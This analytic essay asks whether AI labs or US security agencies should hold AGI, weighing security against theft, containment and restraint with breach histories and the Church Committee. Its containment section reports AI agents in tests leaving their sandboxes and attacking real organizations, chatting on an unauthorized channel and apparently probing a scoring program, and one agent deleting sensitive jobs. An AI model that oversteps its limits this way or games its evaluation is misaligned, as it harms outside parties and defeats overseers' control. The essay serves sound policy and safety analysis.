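# Security competence, restraint, candor and judgment in the custody of AGI

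## The dispute over who should hold AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as skilled people at almost all intellectual work. A few private companies are trying to build it, and politicians, officials and the companies' own executives disagree about whether it should stay in private hands once it exists. The main contenders to hold AGI are the labs and the security agencies. The labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The security agencies are a state's intelligence, defense and federal law enforcement bodies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Defense, also now called the Department of War. Most of the public record on both is American, as are most of the people in the dispute.

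### What a custodian holds

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model, given enough computers. The custodian of an AGI system is the institution that holds this file and decides who may use the system and for what. It usually also decides whether to train a more capable successor and when to release the system to the public.

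The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* replaces the term "nationalization" with custody, release authority, access controls and final decision rights, because different parties can hold these powers. It describes two examples from mid-2026. According to press reports, the NSA was using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model, to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks while Anthropic was withholding the model from the general public. Around the same time, the government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a public version of the model, because it believed that someone had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify the restriction. The government used a model in the first case and restricted access to one in the second, but did not become the owner in either.

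### Forms of government control

In the mildest form, an agency buys access through an ordinary contract. The Cairo Review expects Washington to go further in stages. The first stage is visibility, in which companies report large training runs and security incidents, and government testers evaluate models. An executive order of June 2026 went roughly this far. It created a voluntary 30-day window in which labs can show officials a model before release, and it did not require licenses. The second stage is conditional permission, which gives the state a say over risky deployments and over who may receive the weights. The third would integrate the labs into government work through classified development, secure facilities and priority claims on chips and power. The government would seize the labs only if all this failed, or in a crisis. The Cairo Review considers the most likely outcome to be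 an arrangement like the defense industry's, with private owners, security clearances and government priority in emergencies. China has less need to seize its labs because it can already steer companies through model registration, security reviews and the allocation of computing power.

The government can also compel a company to cooperate at any stage. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the president direct private industry for national defense. On February 24, 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the act to make the company supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026) explained the next day, in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, that whether he could do so depends on exactly what the government demands, and that the statute's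 ambiguities could favor either side. Such an order would leave the model weights with the company but take away its right to refuse.

The government can also take a stake in AI companies. It is already the largest shareholder of the chipmaker Intel and the rare-earths miner MP Materials, according to Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50 percent public stake in the large AI companies. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested 5 percent. A stake that small would bring in money but give the government little control unless it came with special voting rights.

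Larger schemes would merge the companies' work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would eventually absorb the private developers. The developers could still legally train their own models, but manufacturers would sell the most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps later only to the partnership. This would cut the number of leading projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers other candidates: a US nonprofit, an international laboratory modeled on CERN, and a consortium like Intelsat, which once ran the world's communications satellites. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he favors companies with shareholders all over the world, regulated by government but with strong legal protection against expropriation.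 He notes that, as far as the public knew, no national government was then running a frontier AGI effort.

The number of AGI projects is a separate question from who owns them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that centralizing Western development would be bad because it would concentrate power. That objection applies to a single merged company as well as to a government ministry.

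### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for state control in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He imagines a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government that works with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. Researchers need not be on the military payroll, but the core team of a few hundred would move to a secure site.

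He says his main claim is that this will happen, whether or not it is good. But much of the chapter argues that it should happen, and that argument combines several claims that rest on different evidence.

One argument for government custody is the risk of espionage. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably could not stop Chinese intelligence from stealing the weights if it made the theft its top priority. Adequate protection would take extreme vetting of staff, constant monitoring, work inside facilities built for classified material, and physical defense of the data centers, some of which only the state can provide. He considers this reason nearly sufficient on its own. But it shows only that the intelligence agencies must help with protection. Boeing builds stealth aircraft under government secrecy rules and remains a private company. The best reply is in Aschenbrenner's own footnote,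 which points out that private firms make components for nuclear weapons but the government never lets them possess a finished one. That leaves open whether a set of model weights is more like a component or a finished weapon, which the risk of theft does not settle.

Aschenbrenner also objects to private command of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, because it would be a military power of the first rank. He asks the reader to imagine Elon Musk, or a nonprofit's board, with final say over the nuclear arsenal. He argues that a chief executive in that position could plausibly overthrow the government without his employees' cooperation, since AI would by then have replaced most of them. By contrast, he argues, courts, laws and norms have held American state power in check for centuries, including the norm that generals refuse illegal orders. He writes that the labs' special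 governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them, presumably referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 and had him back within days.

The main question is whether existing checks on government would bind a government AGI project. They might not, because if AI can replace the lab employees who might have resisted a coup, it can also replace the officers and analysts who might have refused an order. The Manhattan Project also suggests that a constitutional government could run a secret project largely outside those checks. Aschenbrenner concedes that neither Congress as a body nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests Senate confirmation for the new project's leaders to avoid a repeat. Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. He notes that a handful of congressional leaders had minimal information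 and that Harry Truman learned of the bomb only after Roosevelt's death, and he argues that a technology that automates policing, propaganda and intelligence analysis would be a far better tool for a coup than a bomb was.

Aschenbrenner's remaining domestic claim is that the labs are not serious enough about safety. They are startups under commercial pressure, competition could push all of them to race, and slowing down to solve a safety problem would require them to coordinate. Ordinary regulation would, in his view, be too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week. He wants a chain of command that can weigh competing risks. For example, some measurements of whether the next system will behave as intended might look ambiguous, and a three-month delay would help, but intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He admits that he is not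 confident a government project would handle such decisions competently. This argument is weaker than his case on espionage because it relies on a low opinion of the labs and a hope that the state would do better.

Aschenbrenner also expects the government's response to AGI to be late and clumsy, as it was with the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, the government formed a committee on uranium, but Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research funding. Leo Szilard, the physicist who drafted the letter, believed that official slowness delayed the project by at least a year. The British concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored their report for months, and the full-scale effort began only that December. Aschenbrenner thinks that whether the AGI project will be competent is perhaps the most important open question, and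 that hardly anyone has paid attention to it.

A reader can therefore accept his claims about spies and reject his claims about command. It is equally consistent to want elected officials in charge and think private engineers would guard the files better.

### The positions of 2026

By early 2026 some of the people who would lose control were saying similar things. Futurism reported Sam Altman saying he had long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory. Around the same time he wrote that he was terrified of a world in which AI companies act as if they have more power than the government. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) contrasts his position with that of Anthropic, which appears to see a moral duty to check the government when the government conflicts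 with the company's mission.

Others want public ownership for reasons that have little to do with espionage. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders propose that if the two companies fail financially, Congress should oversee their research as it does the national laboratories, and public utilities should run the data centers. The journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), calls the matter one of sovereignty and argues that the state should use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies without compensation, whether or not they fail.

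Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, opposes both full government ownership of AI companies and government equity stakes in them. He argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that government control would replace competition with political favor and give officials power over a medium of speech. One of his examples is Washington's use of its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He expects officials with similar stakes in AI companies to press them about what their models may output.

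"The government" refers to a different custodian in each of these proposals. Schneier and Sanders have civilian laboratories in mind, while Ackerman is alarmed partly by the AI industry's growing place inside the security state. Neither proposes that the NSA hold the weights. Arguments for or against public ownership don't establish that a particular custodian, such as an intelligence agency or OpenAI, would be a good one.

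### Trusted by whom, and to do what

The question of which side is more trustworthy is incomplete unless it specifies what each side would be trusted to do. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), analyzed trust as a three-place relation, in which one party trusts another with something the first party values. The political theorist Russell Hardin, in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), gave it a similar form, in which A trusts B to do X, and argued that A has grounds for trust when B has its own interest in taking A's interests to heart. Someone might sensibly trust the NSA to keep a file from Chinese spies but not trust it with her email.

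Whether it is reasonable to trust an AGI project depends as much on who is trusting it as on the task. Americans make up about 4.2 percent of the world's population, as Bostrom points out, so a purely American government project would leave everyone else without ownership or a vote. A French citizen and a US senator could agree on every fact about the same agency and still reasonably disagree about whether to trust it. Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that more trust is a poor goal in itself. In her view, people should trust those who deserve it and refuse trust to those who do not, and for that they need evidence about the matter at hand.

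Management scholars have a standard account of what that evidence should cover. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. It traces trust to three perceived characteristics of the trusted party: ability, which is skill in the relevant area; benevolence, which is wanting to do good to the truster apart from any profit motive; and integrity, which is keeping to principles the truster finds acceptable. These can vary independently, so a highly skilled institution may wish harm to those who trust it.

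Applied to the custody of AGI, the model yields four qualities:

- Security competence is the ability to stop the system from being stolen, sabotaged or getting out of its confines.
- Restraint is not using the system against the people one is meant to serve, even when able and tempted to.
- Candor is telling overseers promptly and unasked what they need to know, including what reflects badly on oneself.
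- Judgment is estimating risks accurately, acting in proportion to them and changing course when the evidence changes.

Overseers are the legislatures, courts, inspectors general, regulators, boards and outside auditors entitled to check a custodian. Security competence covers both the older task of preventing theft and containment, which means keeping the AI system itself from acting outside the limits set for it.

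Security competence and judgment are both kinds of ability, though a custodian that misjudges a risk because an accurate estimate would hurt its finances or standing fails in integrity. Candor is part of integrity. Restraint corresponds most closely to benevolence, but only loosely. An agency may refrain from spying on citizens because a court would stop it rather than out of good will, and citizens are no worse off as long as the court keeps working. Aschenbrenner's arguments can be sorted by the same four qualities. His argument about espionage concerns security competence, the one about the chain of command mostly concerns restraint, and the one about the three-month delay concerns judgment. He says little about candor beyond the footnote about Congress and the Manhattan Project.

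One custodian dominates another if it is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. The claim to test is that neither the agencies nor the labs dominate, because each side leads on different qualities. In the simplest version of this claim, the agencies lead on security competence because their job is to keep secrets from foreign spies, and the labs lead on restraint because they have no powers of arrest and no decades-long record of domestic surveillance. That version leaves out candor and judgment, and it may be wrong about security competence and restraint.

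## Security competence against theft and escape

Security competence includes containing the AI as well as preventing theft and sabotage, whether by foreign spies, criminals or the custodian's own employees. Containment is a separate task because an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own by operating computers, can attack an outsider's network even though nobody has stolen anything. The usual reason for giving AGI to the security agencies is that they guard secrets, which qualifies them for only part of the job.

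Secrecy differs from security. It limits who knows about a thing, which may not stop the people who most want it. Despite the Manhattan Project's secrecy, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Secrecy can also weaken oversight and hide a breach from the people who ought to fix it.

Skill at building AI, or at breaking into other people's computers, doesn't guarantee good security. The CIA unit that lost the agency's hacking tools in 2016 was expert at penetrating foreign networks. Anthropic, which built Mythos, left some of its tests open to the internet by mistake.

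### RAND's five security levels

The standard scale for rating security against theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit research organization RAND. Its researchers interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and the labs. They listed 38 ways of stealing model weights, estimated which kinds of attacker could use each, and defined five security levels (SL) by the strongest attacker a system could probably withstand.

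| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Some of the measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Insider-threat program, tightly restricted access to the weights, two independent layers of defense |
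| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers of defense |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely separate network except in production use, eight layers of defense |

SL4 should stop the kind of operation that leading states can run more than a hundred times a year. SL5 is for the handful of targets on which they use their best people and tools. AGI weights would surely be among those targets, so SL5 is the level that matters for custody. RAND's researchers wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Part of the difficulty is that a company selling access to a model has to keep the model connected to its customers, and the researchers thought doing so at SL5 would require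 more development.

The upper levels rest on expert judgment, and the experts disagreed. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no defense would seriously hinder the most capable states. The standard is still being developed, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is only the first revision of a set of SL5 requirements for AI data centers.

RAND's scale also covers only the weights. A model's weights fill terabytes, which makes bulk copying easier to notice. Labs also have algorithmic insights, the techniques that make training cheaper or models better. These are much harder to contain because, as a later RAND report points out, they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Even if a custodian reached SL5 for its weights, an employee who changed jobs could still take the techniques for its next model with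 them.

### What level the labs have reached

Lisa Thiergart estimated in *Security*, a May 2025 talk, that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate, since the labs do not publish their levels. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants US labs to have the option of SL5 within three years. About a year later, the commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) put the labs at broadly SL3, which would mean that they can probably stop criminals and ordinary insiders but not a determined state.

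*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's 186-page risk report, says that Anthropic designed its current protections against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The protections explicitly exclude sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel methods. Anthropic adds that no leading AI developer meets that higher standard. Its admission about its own protections is good evidence because it goes against the company's interest. Its claim about rivals is weaker evidence, since Anthropic cannot see their internal security and benefits if readers think everyone has the same problem.

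The company expects the problem to get harder. Its computing is spreading across more providers with varying security, and attackers are getting better AI tools faster than defenders are improving. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as labs close off other ways of copying a model's abilities, such as training a rival model on its answers.

The labs' plans for protecting their model weights differ in ambition. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a commentary from August 2025, found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights from states, and judged that it was not on track to do so in time. Google DeepMind's plans stopped at SL4, which it reserved for AI that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI intended to write a security standard later. In 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments.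 Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the policy now recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, up to and including the chief executive, and that it names SL4.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals, is the best evidence of how far one lab has got. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October 19 it had built prototype isolated environments, mainly to measure how much they would slow its staff, and planned to run some models in such environments soon. The company had not put the same effort into physical security. It aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 1, 2027, but says it cannot guarantee any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers.

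That timetable is uncomfortable because the same Anthropic roadmap says that AI could plausibly do the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, some months before the improvements are due.

### What people have taken from the labs

RAND's researchers counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. They cite press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither case is much evidence of how well a lab protects a model it intends to keep to itself. Meta, for instance, had already shared its model with outside researchers.

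The other known losses involve information or access. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. Anthropic had three lapses in the spring of 2026. It revealed Mythos Preview, an early version of the model, sooner than it intended, and it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Then in April some contractors at its data-labeling vendors gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview. They had access for roughly two weeks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The company was slow to notice but shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and it says that nobody obtained weights or customer data.

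*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that all the leading US labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated," meaning infiltrated by Chinese Communist Party spies. Jeremie and Edouard Harris spent a year studying how a government-backed superintelligence project might work and interviewed more than 100 people, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals and lab researchers.

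The claim rests on three kinds of evidence. The first is the opinion of an unnamed former defense official with long counterintelligence experience. The second is testimony from anonymous lab employees, some of whom had said in an earlier investigation that state actors were regularly stealing model weights. One researcher described a running joke that his employer was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything it did. The third is a set of public cases cited in a footnote, including the Google engineer, attempts to trick OpenAI employees into giving hackers access, and the theft of a Microsoft cryptographic key by Chinese state hackers.

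This evidence matters, and some of the interviewees were in a position to know. The public cases show that China tries hard and sometimes succeeds, but they fall far short of showing that it is inside every lab. The word "penetrated" is also ambiguous, since it could mean one informant among thousands of employees or a complete copy of the weights. The evidence makes an informant quite likely at most large labs, but does little to establish that the weights have been copied. Harris and Harris also say the United States should assume China knows every algorithmic secret that American labs have. That is a reasonable assumption for planning, but it has much less support as a finding of fact.

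One of their sources, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the labs knew about the danger and did not care. In his view, nobody would lose a job over bad security, but a lab that slowed down to fix it could lose the race. He admitted he was guessing at his former employer's thinking. His account of the incentives is still plausible, and it would apply equally to an agency racing a foreign rival.

### The agencies' record

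The government's losses are better documented than the labs', and many are worse. The largest was at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handled background checks for security clearances. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers had taken the background-check records of 21.5 million people, including 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. Officials attributed the theft to China. *The OPM Data Breach*, a 2016 report by the Republican majority of the House oversight committee, concluded that the office's leaders had ignored repeated warnings from their inspector general. OPM is a civilian personnel office, so the breach is weak evidence about how well the NSA guards its own files, but it does show that the security agencies depend on less secure parts of the government to protect sensitive records.

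The agencies have also lost their own hacking tools. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools that belonged to the NSA. Other governments' hackers soon used one of them in two attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya. RAND cites estimates that WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries and that NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage. The US government has never publicly explained how the NSA lost the tools.

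The CIA's loss is the most instructive because its own investigators documented it. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing the agency's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The CIA's WikiLeaks Task Force reported that October that an employee had taken at least 180 gigabytes of data, and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes. It could not be more precise because the network did not monitor users' activity. Staff shared administrator passwords, and the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. The unit had put building cyberweapons ahead of protecting them. The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks published the material, about a year after it was taken. The task force said that if a foreign state had taken the files and kept quiet, the agency might still not know. A court later sentenced Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer who had fallen out with his managers, to 40 years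 in prison for the theft and other crimes.

RAND includes disgruntled employees among the attackers an SL3 system should stop. The CIA's network, which held Top Secret material, failed to meet at least that part of SL3, the level outside observers now credit to the labs. RAND's benchmark for SL5 lists Top Secret protection as only one of many items.

Jack Teixeira's case had less to do with technology. Teixeira, a 21-year-old computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance, posted classified documents about the war in Ukraine and other subjects to an online chat group. Officials noticed only when the documents spread more widely in April 2023. The Air Force's inspector general found that people in his unit had seen him looking at intelligence he had no reason to read and had not reported all they knew. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, and Teixeira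 received a 15-year prison sentence.

More breaches followed in 2025:

- In March, senior officials including Hegseth discussed imminent strikes on Yemen in a commercial messaging app, in a group to which one of them had added a journalist by mistake.
- In April, the Treasury's main bank regulator told Congress that intruders had read its officials' email. Bloomberg reported that they had been doing so for more than a year.
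- In July, attackers exploiting a flaw in Microsoft software got into many organizations, among them the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear arsenal. The Energy Department said that the attack had affected very few systems.
- The same month, the press reported a Homeland Security memo saying that Chinese hackers had spent most of 2024 inside one state's Army National Guard network.
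- In August, the federal courts acknowledged sophisticated attacks on their electronic filing system.

Not all of these were failures by security agencies, and as far as the public knows, none exposed anything as closely held as a weapons design. The Yemen episode may matter most for AGI because no hacker was involved. The officials in charge bypassed the secure systems their own departments had built for them, and a system that keeps outsiders out does not protect against people with authorized access.

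### Why the agencies' successes go unseen

It is hard to judge an institution's competence from a list of breaches without some idea of how many secrets it has kept. The public, by design, doesn't know that number and can look only at secrets that have since come out. The Air Force flew the F-117 stealth aircraft for seven years before acknowledging it in 1988. The government did not admit that the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs its spy satellites, existed until 1992, about 31 years after its founding. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments, and the public got the full story only in 2020.

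These successes are impressive, and there must be others that outsiders will never hear of. But they mostly involved keeping secrets from the public and from middling powers. The Washington Post reported that the Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's machines because they suspected the company's Western ties. Governments like those would be the ones trying to steal AGI weights.

Failures also go unseen. The national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and such intrusions usually last for years before anyone finds them. A clean record at an agency or a lab could therefore mean either good defenses or thefts that never came to light. The labs have also been prime targets for only a few years, whereas the agencies have faced foreign intelligence services for more than seventy. For both reasons, counts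 of known breaches are almost useless for comparing the institutions.

The better case for the agencies is that they can investigate employees' finances and foreign contacts, run agents inside the intelligence services trying to steal from them, and warn the target when they learn of a plot. They can also work in guarded buildings on networks disconnected from the internet, since they have no paying customers to serve. No lab can do all of this, and some of it would be illegal for a private company.

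The government's security advantage is smaller than it looks. Several national security professionals told Harris and Harris that the Top Secret clearance process is too slow and neglects useful information, some of it public. One expert said the system can miss a criminal record if the applicant has moved across the country. Thiergart also thinks the process is too slow for the AI industry. She adds that the strict compartmentalization typical of classified work would reduce productivity too much, and that leading labs rely heavily on foreign staff whom they could not replace. An agency that took over AGI development would have to loosen its rules or lose many of the people who know how to build the system.

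### Systems that reached the outside world

No agency has a public record of containing an advanced AI system. The labs do, and in 2026 it went badly.

OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a large group of its agents, which were supposed to be isolated from the outside world. From July 11 to 13, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* by METR (August 2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), OpenAI concluded on July 20, several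 days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, that its agents were probably responsible.

Anthropic then reviewed its own past tests. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that three Anthropic models had broken into real organizations, going back to April, during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, stresses that the company had missed all three breaches until OpenAI's trouble prompted the review, and takes this as a reason to doubt its assurance that it would notice if its models were misbehaving.

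The two labs failed in somewhat different ways. OpenAI believed it had isolated its agents, but they got out. Anthropic's models had internet access because people made a mistake, so no barrier was in place. The models' use of that access is still a problem, but a careful engineer could have prevented Anthropic's failure with ordinary checks.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had similar trouble. In late July it ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models, which it had deliberately given internet access and stripped of their usual safeguards. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The most serious was an attempt to plant malicious code in a public software project. The institute is a civilian research body, so this is not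 direct evidence about the NSA, but it does count against the idea that public ownership leads to containment.

Some security failures happen entirely inside a company. Anthropic's August risk report describes an employee's AI agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a computer cluster with very sensitive contents. The system did not log that employee's use of AI, and the company learned about the agent only because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no record to check this against.

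According to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic responded by pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks and extending its monitoring to most internal use of agents. Most of that training has since resumed. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low," mainly because of the UK tests.

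None of these incidents involved a model copying its own weights to an outside computer, the AI equivalent of a theft. Anthropic argues it would catch and limit such an escape, but Mowshowitz finds its argument unconvincing. Thiergart thinks security teams should treat advanced AI systems as a new kind of insider threat. In her view, no design can hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, and containment only provides time to find a better answer.

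The agencies' closest experience is with malicious software. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It then spread far beyond the plant, out of its makers' control, and by September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted roughly 100,000 infected computers. The attack also shows that isolation is a limited defense, because the worm reached Natanz control systems that had no connection to the internet.

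An agency could still contain a model better than a lab does by testing it on a network with no outside connection, where it could not attack Hugging Face. But this benefit lasts only until the agency uses the model for work that requires a connection. An agency that wanted AGI for cyber operations, which is roughly how the NSA was already using Mythos, would have to connect it to outside networks.

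### One project or several

So far the comparison has assumed that somebody takes over the labs as they are. Many people who favor a government role also want to merge the labs. They argue that a merged project would be easier to defend because it would have fewer security systems and perhaps fewer models to protect, leaving fewer points where an intruder could get in. Forethought accepts this and adds that one project would have more money for security than any single lab, and better access to the government's own protections.

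Suppose, for illustration, that four labs hold models of about equal value and that each has a 20 percent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 percent. A merged project could therefore be more than twice as likely to lose its weights as any single lab, and a theft would still be less likely overall.

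That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the labs' risks are independent. But labs buy from the same suppliers, rent computers from the same cloud companies and face the same foreign services, so a method that works on one may well work on the others. If the four labs were all vulnerable in the same years, the chance of at least one theft would be 20 percent, and a merger would help only if the new project were safer than a single lab is now. The actual situation lies somewhere between these two cases.

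Forethought also expects a merger to attract more serious and earlier attacks, leaving the single project less time to prepare. The project could grow to have more employees and buildings to protect than the separate labs had. Several projects could also have strong security if the government provided or required it. Forethought concludes that a single project's weights would probably be harder to steal, but that the overall effect on theft is unclear. It suspects that a merger would do more to keep weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has both the skill to steal from a well-guarded project and the strongest reason to try.

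The risk of sabotage is a reason not to merge AI projects. Thiergart argues that once AI does most of the work of AI research, an attack that sets a project back by weeks might make it lose the lead permanently. If there were four projects, a saboteur would have to cripple all of them.

### Who is ahead on each task

The agencies are ahead of the labs in protecting against theft and sabotage, and the evidence for this is moderately good. They have legal powers, intelligence about attackers and isolated facilities that no lab can match. Anthropic says that it cannot stop a determined state, and RAND's researchers thought that SL5 would probably need the agencies' help. But the CIA and the NSA have lost some of their most dangerous tools, and the CIA did not notice its loss for a year. The agencies' lead is therefore much clearer in their capabilities than in their record. They can also share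 their advantage with a lab by vetting its staff, testing its defenses and warning it about spies, as the government does with Boeing.

The labs have a slight advantage over the agencies in containment. They employ most of the people who understand how advanced AI systems behave, and they have had real failures to learn from, though they didn't notice some of them for weeks or months. The agencies have no public record of containing such systems, so the labs' lead comes from experience rather than demonstrated success. An agency could overtake the labs if it hired enough of their people and ran its own advanced agents for a year without incident.

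The claim that the agencies lead on security competence therefore holds for theft but not for escape. People who mainly fear Chinese espionage have some reason to prefer the NSA as custodian, and more reason to want it as a guard. There is not yet a good reason to prefer the NSA for those who worry more about an AI system acting on its own.

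## Restraint from domestic misuse

A custodian can guard an AGI system perfectly and still use it against the people the custodian is meant to serve. Restraint rules out mass surveillance, which is the collection or analysis of private information about large numbers of citizens without particular reason to suspect them. It also rules out punishing critics and manipulating politics, for example by tilting the answers a popular AI assistant gives voters. The most extreme misuse is seizing power. An American security agency is meant to serve the residents of the United States. A lab's obligations are harder to define because its users live all over the world, but they cover at least those users and the public of the country where it operates.

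Restraint requires more than obeying the law. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. Agencies have maintained that they may buy similar data from commercial brokers without one, and the NSA's director confirmed in a letter published in January 2024 that the agency was buying records of Americans' internet use. These purchases were probably lawful, but a custodian that fed such records on the whole population into an AGI would be carrying out mass surveillance, even if its lawyers considered it legal.

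Weakness can also look like restraint. A software company has no police or prisons, so it deserves no credit for never having jailed anyone.

### Why a clean record can mislead

How often an institution abuses its power depends on its opportunities, how much it stands to gain and its disposition. Outsiders see only the abuses that come to light and have to guess the institution's disposition from those.

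Suppose, for illustration, that half of all institutions are restrained and misuse a power on 1 percent of the occasions when doing so would help them, while the other half misuse it on 20 percent. If an institution has never had such an occasion, its clean record is no evidence of restraint, and the chance that it is restrained stays at 50 percent. After 20 such occasions with no known misuse, the chance rises to about 99 percent if outsiders would discover every misuse. If they would discover only one in four, the same record is weaker evidence, and the chance rises only to about 73 percent.

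A lab's good behavior before it had an AGI would be poor evidence of how it would behave afterward, because it may have behaved well mainly for lack of means. Without an AGI, it could hardly have run a secret police force even if it had wanted to, since it had no informants and no powers of arrest. With one, it would have software that could read what its users type, break into networks, argue with millions of people individually and do the work of thousands of obedient employees.

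An agency that gains an AGI already has legal powers and a long record, but labor has limited what it could do. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 91,000 people and used well over 150,000 informants to watch a country of 16 million, and American agencies have long collected more than their analysts can read. AGI would remove that limit, so the agency's record may understate what it would do. The record is still a better guide than the agency's legal powers, because it shows how the agency behaved with powers of a similar kind.

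### What the Church Committee found

That record includes decades of serious abuse. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies after press reports of domestic spying. It found that the FBI's headquarters had opened more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files and at one point kept a list of at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency. The CIA had opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters between 1953 and 1973. The NSA had obtained millions of private telegrams from three telegraph companies under a secret arrangement from 1947 to 1975.

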